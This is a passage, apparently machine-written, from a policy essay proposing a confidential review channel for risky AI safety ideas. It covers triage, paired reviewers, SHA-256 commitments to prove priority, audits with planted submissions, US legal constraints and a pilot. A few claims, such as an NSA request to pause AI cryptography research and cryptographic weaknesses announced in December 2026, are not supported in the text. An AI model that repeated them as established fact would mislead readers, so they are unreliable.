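| The proposed NeurIPS panel | Evidence for a safety claim in a paper | Five to seven experts | A short public statement |

Only her personal contacts and AI companies might read the full method. Her contacts may not have the expertise to judge it, and a company would have a commercial interest in it.

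There is no sign that anyone launched a dedicated channel for such ideas in 2025 or 2026. Groups that review dangerous ideas have good reason not to advertise, so private channels may exist, but newcomers can't use them without knowing about them.

People without a job or contacts in AI safety have nowhere to send the full technical details of a risky idea in confidence. They need independent experts to judge whether the idea works and how dangerous it is, and to advise them on what to publish, what to hold back and whom to tell.

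## Could a confidential channel for AI safety proposals avoid these failures?

A confidential review channel could probably avoid the worst harms of secrecy orders, because it would have no power to silence anyone and its advice would expire. It would be less effective at stopping dangerous ideas, since reckless authors could bypass it. Nobody has built the channel described here. It combines parts of earlier schemes, and its time limits are guesses that a trial would have to test.

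### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a librarian who studies AI in the evenings trains a small language model to write out its reasoning using a vocabulary of 1,000 common words. She hopes this will make it easier for people to spot signs of deception in its reasoning. But the model also starts solving about a third more logic puzzles. If that gain is real, anyone could use her method to build more capable systems, so she doesn't want to post it on a forum.

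She first sends the channel an abstract of up to 200 words that leaves out the method. In it, she says that she has changed how a model writes its reasoning, that the change seems to make the model better at puzzles, and that she has told nobody. She also fills in a short form about what harm she fears, who else might have the idea, and whether she plans to patent it.

A staff member reads the librarian's abstract within three working days and can reject it, send her published work that already covers it, or ask for the full text. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes a similar first step for review boards inside AI companies, whose members would read a paper's abstract and skim the rest to see whether it needed a full review. The staff member can't tell from the librarian's abstract whether the gain is real, so they ask for the full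 text.

The channel chooses two reviewers from different organisations, who promise not to use or share what they read. They have two weeks, a limit that Wasil and colleagues also suggest, and each writes an opinion before seeing the other's. They answer four questions:

- Does the method work?
- Who probably knows about it already?
- What could someone do with it that they can't do now?
- What would other people lose if the author kept it secret?

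One reviewer asks, through the staff, how the librarian marked the puzzles. Her marking program accepted only answers in plain words. The model had already been solving those puzzles, but in phrases the program did not recognise. When she marks the answers by hand, the gain disappears. The other reviewer finds two published papers on similar methods. Both reviewers advise her to publish and give their reasons in writing.

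If the gain had been real, they could have advised her to leave out some details, share the method only with certain people or hold all of it back, and she could have refused. Advice to hold something back would expire after six months unless the channel made a new decision, with new reasons and at least one new reviewer. If nobody decided in time, the case would go to an appeal panel and the channel would have to report it as overdue.

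She could also appeal at any time to three people who had not reviewed the idea, one of whom she would choose from a published list. Twice a year, the channel would publish how many ideas it received and turned away, what its reviewers advised, how long they took and how many appeals succeeded. It would publish only totals, because a notice about each restricted idea could show other people where to look.

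### Proving who had the idea first

An author who agrees to wait before publishing risks losing the credit. In 1676, Robert Hooke protected his claim to his law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), which anyone could check by comparing the letters. Wasil and colleagues, who tell this story, give the solution as *Ut Pondus sic Tensio*, which can't be right because the anagram has no *p* or *d*.

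Many phrases can share the same letters, so an anagram is weak evidence. A cryptographic hash, like those Anthropic publishes for the software flaws it finds, is much stronger. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The librarian could use it as follows:

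1. She writes out her idea, *m*, and adds a long random number, *r*.
2. She computes the hash *h* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that she joins the two end to end. She keeps *r* and *m* secret.
3. She sends *h* to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result.
4. If someone else later publishes the idea, she reveals *r* and *m*. Anyone can recompute the hash and see that it matches the dated one.

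The random number stops a rival who suspects what she is working on from finding her sentence by having a program hash millions of likely ones and look for a match. The rival would also have to guess the number, which has about as many possible values as there are possible hashes.

A timestamping service could falsify the date or lose control of its signing key, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 might affect its signatures. So the librarian should record the hash in at least two unrelated places, such as a timestamping service and a newspaper notice.

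A hash does not show who wrote the text. A dishonest author could also record a hundred contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. The channel's log would make this harder by showing how many ideas each author had submitted. A hash does not secure a patent either, since the United States generally gives the patent to the first inventor to apply.

### False alarms and missed dangers

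Two reviewers would judge whether the channel should advise holding an idea back, and a third would decide if they disagreed. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 20 of them dangerous, this rule would catch about 19 of the dangerous ideas and restrict about seven harmless ones. Requiring the first two reviewers to agree would catch about three fewer dangerous ideas. They would disagree about fewer than 100 of the 1,000 submissions, so the third reviewer would add little work.

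A third reviewer does not help if none of the three knows that an idea is already public. The Army's evaluators did not know this about Adi Shamir's method. The channel's reviewers would therefore have to say who else probably knew about an idea, and they could ask the author. Authors could ignore a false alarm, but careful ones would usually follow the reviewers' advice, so most of the harm from false alarms would fall on them.

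To look for missed dangers, an outside auditor would recheck some finished cases without knowing the original advice. A random sample would reveal little because missed dangers would be rare. In the example above, even an auditor who read 100 of the cleared ideas and made no mistakes would have only about a 6% chance of finding a missed danger.

The auditor should therefore concentrate on cases that divided the reviewers, and plant test submissions, such as disguised versions of flaws that companies have since fixed. If the channel misses one dangerous idea in ten, planting 20 would reveal at least one miss about 88% of the time. The auditor should also read some of the abstracts that staff turned away, because reviewers never see ideas mistakenly rejected at that stage.

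Audits take experts' time and expose ideas to more readers. They can improve later decisions, but they can't recall a dangerous method that its author has already published. They also wouldn't reliably catch an idea like Leo Szilard's chain reaction, which was impractical until someone else made another discovery.

### Leaks and lost innovation

The best protection against leaks is to show the full text to few people. Reviewers would read it on the channel's own computers, without making copies, and staff who handled abstracts would not be able to open it.

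The channel would delete the text 60 days after giving its advice and keep only the hash, the advice and the reasons. If the case came up again, the author could resend the text and the channel could use the hash to check that it was unchanged. Deletion would leave less for a thief to steal, but the auditor would have to choose cases within those 60 days. Limiting the number of readers would also stop reviewers from consulting a colleague who might know more. The channel could do nothing if an author had already told friends about the idea, or if someone else discovered it independently.

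Expiry dates and managed access would limit the loss of innovation, but each renewal would take up reviewers' time and each approved researcher would be another person who could leak a proposal.

Wasil and colleagues suggest another way to end secrecy. Researchers at an AI company would put a dated paper in a private repository, with a statement of why they were not publishing it. They would publish the paper once another team published a similar finding, or could choose to publish it after a set period. The channel could adopt this rule, since secrecy achieves little once an idea is public. But someone would have to decide whether two findings were similar enough. Wasil and colleagues also expect the two teams to share the credit.

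None of this helps much with an idea hazard, which has no harmless part to release. The author can only wait, and others can't build on the idea in the meantime.

### Would weak submissions swamp the reviewers?

During the Second World War, the US government asked the public for inventions that might help the armed forces. The National Inventors Council, set up in 1940 and led by the engineer Charles Kettering, reviewed them. Time's *Crackpot Holiday* reports that the council examined 29,300 inventions in about its first year, including a harness for seals that would tow torpedoes and a death-ray gun that had put its inventor in hospital.

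The total had reached 200,000 by the time the newspaper article *Have You Any Ideas for 'Secret Weapons'?* appeared, after the Normandy landings. Many people sent the same idea. When German submarines were most dangerous, the council received about 100 letters a day suggesting nets to protect ships from torpedoes.

Some of the ideas were good. The article describes a signalling mirror that could flash sunlight at a pilot up to ten miles away, and an army sergeant's new design for a field kitchen, which the army accepted within 24 hours. But the article is an appeal for more ideas, so it stresses the successes, and it gives no total for ideas adopted.

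The Naval Consulting Board, a similar body from the First World War, received about 11,000 suggestions and sent 110 of them, about 1%, to its subcommittees for evaluation, according to the National Park Service. Only one, a flight simulator for training pilots, went into production during the war.

Good triage can make such numbers manageable. Spending ten minutes on each of 29,300 abstracts would take about 4,900 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. If 1% then went to two reviewers for a day each, the reviews would take about as long again. The channel could also limit each person to one open submission and publish answers to common ideas, which would have dealt with most of the letters about torpedo nets.

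An AI channel would probably receive far fewer ideas, because it would accept only those their authors thought too risky to publish. However, people with worthless ideas may be especially likely to think them dangerous. Language models can also turn a vague thought into a polished proposal in minutes, so the staff could learn very little about an idea from how well it was written.

Quick triage will still reject some good ideas. Time's *National Defense* describes an inventor who slipped into the office of Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, while a sentry was at lunch. He sold Roosevelt a device that made a successful minefield in the North Sea possible. The magazine may have embellished the story, but it is a good reason to audit the rejected abstracts.

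### Reviewers who could exploit the idea

Many of the people best able to judge a new training method work for companies that could profit from it. Congress considered a similar problem in 1946, in a bill to create a national science foundation. *Government Assistance to Invention and Research* (Jibrin and Corry, 1960) explains that the bill would have made inventions that the foundation's employees made in their assigned work freely available to the public. Its sponsor, Wilbur Mills, said outside organisations could then "safely confide" their results to the staff without fearing that an employee would patent them. The bill died at the end of the session.

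Mills's solution took away the profit from stealing an idea, but it would make a hazardous idea public. The channel could instead require reviewers to give the author any patent rights based on what they had read. The author could also name companies whose employees must not see the idea, and at least one reviewer should have no ties to an AI developer. But a reviewer without such ties may not know which methods companies already use in secret, so excluding all company employees would make the advice worse.

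Honest reviewers also need protection, because a reviewer who was already working on a similar method might later be accused of theft. Before reading a submission, the reviewer could record a hash of their own notes, which would help settle whether they already had the idea.

Wasil and colleagues raise a different worry, that members of a company's internal review board might fear retaliation for advising against a release their leaders wanted. An outside channel would have a milder version of this problem if it asked an employee to judge an idea that might embarrass their company. The channel should publish the names of all its reviewers but not who read which idea.

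These rules would deter obvious theft, but a reviewer could still steer their employer towards a promising method, and the author would probably never find out.

### People who would not submit, and people who should not

Someone with a very dangerous idea may think it is safe, want credit immediately or mean to do harm. A voluntary channel would not reach such people, but it could still reduce the danger from others. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, persuading five of ten people with the same harmful idea to keep quiet cuts the chance of its release from 82% to 58%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people who seek advice are likely to be more careful already.

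The channel could attract more authors if its reviews were useful to them. A 1983 draft of the *Invention Evaluation and Transfer Assistance Act* argued that firms and investors are far more willing to consider an independent inventor's idea after competent reviewers have found merit in it. A newcomer to AI safety might value a favourable review for the same reason. Funders and conferences could also ask authors of risky work whether they had sought outside advice.

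Some submissions would come from people who wanted help with an attack. They could learn from the reviewers whether a harmful method worked and even how to fix it. Reviewers should therefore not correct or improve a method that they advise holding back, and an author would have to prove their identity before receiving detailed comments on such a method. The identity check would put off some honest people who wanted to stay anonymous, and a determined attacker could get around this check by submitting the idea through someone with a clean record.

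### A store of dangerous ideas

A collection of ideas that experts consider dangerous would be an obvious target for thieves. Deleting the full texts would help, but the reviewers' reasons could still reveal which ideas worked. The channel should encrypt the reasons for each case separately, so that one stolen password would not expose them all.

An institution can also lose track of its files without theft. In 2003, someone who had sent an idea to the National Inventors Council during the war tried to find it. The government had moved the council to the private sector in 1973, under the Academy of Applied Science and the Franklin Pierce Law Center. Cavicchi writes in *The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files* that nobody he asked at the law school knew where the files were. He traced them to the National Archives, where they were still closed to the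 public.

The first two boxes of plans and drawings were missing. Someone had signed them out without leaving a name. Officials had also destroyed most of the inventors' original letters under a disposal rule meant for a different kind of file. The inventors who wrote those letters could no longer use the council's records to show what they had sent.

The council's files were therefore too secret and too poorly protected. A new channel should record every time someone opens a text, and decide before it starts who will take over or destroy its files if it closes. An author with a dated hash of their text would not need the channel's files to prove they had the idea first.

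### What US law allows the government to do

A private channel can promise confidentiality, but a US court can still order disclosure. A federal grand jury investigating a crime can subpoena documents or testimony, and the channel would have to comply unless a judge found the demand unreasonable or oppressive. In a civil lawsuit, a judge can limit access to confidential research but does not have to. Federal law has no general privilege for scientific reviewers like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer.

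The channel could delete texts so that it couldn't be forced to hand them over. It would have to delete them on a fixed schedule and stop if it received or expected a subpoena, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. It could also promise to tell authors about any demand for their texts unless the law forbade it.

Export rules are a less obvious problem. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. The channel may therefore need a licence before showing some submissions to a reviewer in California who is a French citizen on a work visa.

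The regulations generally exempt published information and research that its authors intend, and are free, to publish. An idea in a confidential channel may not qualify for either exemption. The librarian could therefore face fewer export restrictions by posting her method online than by asking a foreign expert whether posting it was safe. The channel could probably share many general training methods with a reviewer from an allied country without a licence, but it would need a lawyer to check the riskier ones. Using only American reviewers would be simpler, but would exclude much of the field.

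If an author applied for a patent and received a secrecy order, a reviewer who knew about the order could commit a crime by disclosing the invention. The channel should therefore ask about patents before it accepts the full text.

Officials generally can't classify a private person's idea. The 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapon designs, which are "born secret", are an exception, so the channel should refuse them. Government funding could also give officials a claim to control the files.

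Officials could still ask the channel to delay an idea, as the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. A small organisation might find such a request hard to refuse. The channel could at least publish how many requests it received and how many it accepted.

### Who should run it?

| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback | Protection of its files in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
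| Non-profit | Can be independent of both companies and governments | May depend on one donor, or close | A court can order it to hand them over |
| Government institute | Has secure buildings and can alert officials quickly | May favour secrecy, and some authors won't trust it | Officials may already have access, and the public can request records |
| International body | Can use reviewers from many countries | Slow to create, and members may disagree | Strong if the US formally recognises its immunity |

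A government institute would be best placed to act on an urgent warning. The army could accept the sergeant's field kitchen within a day because the National Inventors Council dealt directly with the armed services. But an institute that reported to a defence or intelligence agency would have the same conflict of interest as the NSA. The 1983 draft also warned that good evaluators of inventions would "probably not work well in a large bureaucratic organization".

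Freedom of information law could also force a US agency to release a proposal submitted in confidence. Agencies may withhold confidential commercial information, but in 1974 a federal appeals court held that a noncommercial scientist's research design did not count as commercial. Another exemption might protect a hazardous proposal, but its author could not be certain of that when submitting it.

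An international body would suit a danger that crosses borders, and US law makes the archives of recognised international organisations inviolable. But governments could spend years negotiating who would run it and which reviewers to accept. Members might also demand to see one another's submissions, which would mean more people read each one.

A non-profit is probably the best place to start, because it could open soon and would be the easiest to close if it failed. It should take money from several sources, with no AI company as its main funder, and someone outside it should appoint the appeal panel and the auditor. Wasil and colleagues also recommend a gradual approach, in which each AI company starts with its own board and an outside organisation could manage the review later.

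### A one-year pilot

The pilot could accept up to 200 submissions on methods for training and testing AI systems. It would refer biological hazards and ordinary software flaws to the specialists who already handle them. If 40 submissions deserved full review and an auditor planted another 40 as tests, the reviewers would need about 170 working days at one day per reading. That is less than one person's working year, although half of those days would be spent on the planted submissions.

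The organisers should pay the reviewers. Before the pilot begins, they should also publish the results that would count as failure:

| Measure | Failure |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Fewer than 20 qualified reviewers agree to take part |
| Demand | Fewer than ten real submissions deserve a full review |
| Speed | More than half of full reviews take longer than six weeks |
| Planted dangerous ideas | Reviewers catch fewer than 16 of 20 |
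| Planted harmless ideas | Reviewers advise holding back more than three of 20 |
| Agreement | Pairs of reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance |
| Usefulness | Most authors say the advice did not affect what they did |
| Security | A full text gets out through the channel |

A test with 20 planted ideas can distinguish good reviewers from poor ones, but not from slightly worse ones. A channel that catches 90% of dangerous ideas would pass the test about 96% of the time, while one that catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time.

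Agreement between reviewers should be compared with the rate expected by chance, because most submissions will be harmless. Two reviewers who each flagged 10% of ideas at random would still agree 82% of the time, mostly by clearing the same ones. A high rate of agreement alone would therefore not show that the reviewers had any skill.

The auditor could test security by giving each reader a slightly different copy of a planted idea. If a copy appeared in public, its wording would identify the source. This test would not detect a reviewer who quietly passed an idea to an employer, so finding no leaks would be only weak evidence that the channel was secure.

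The auditor, rather than the host, should decide whether the pilot has failed. The channel should close after a year unless the auditor recommends continuing it. Otherwise it could continue, as many secrecy orders have, only because nobody ended it.
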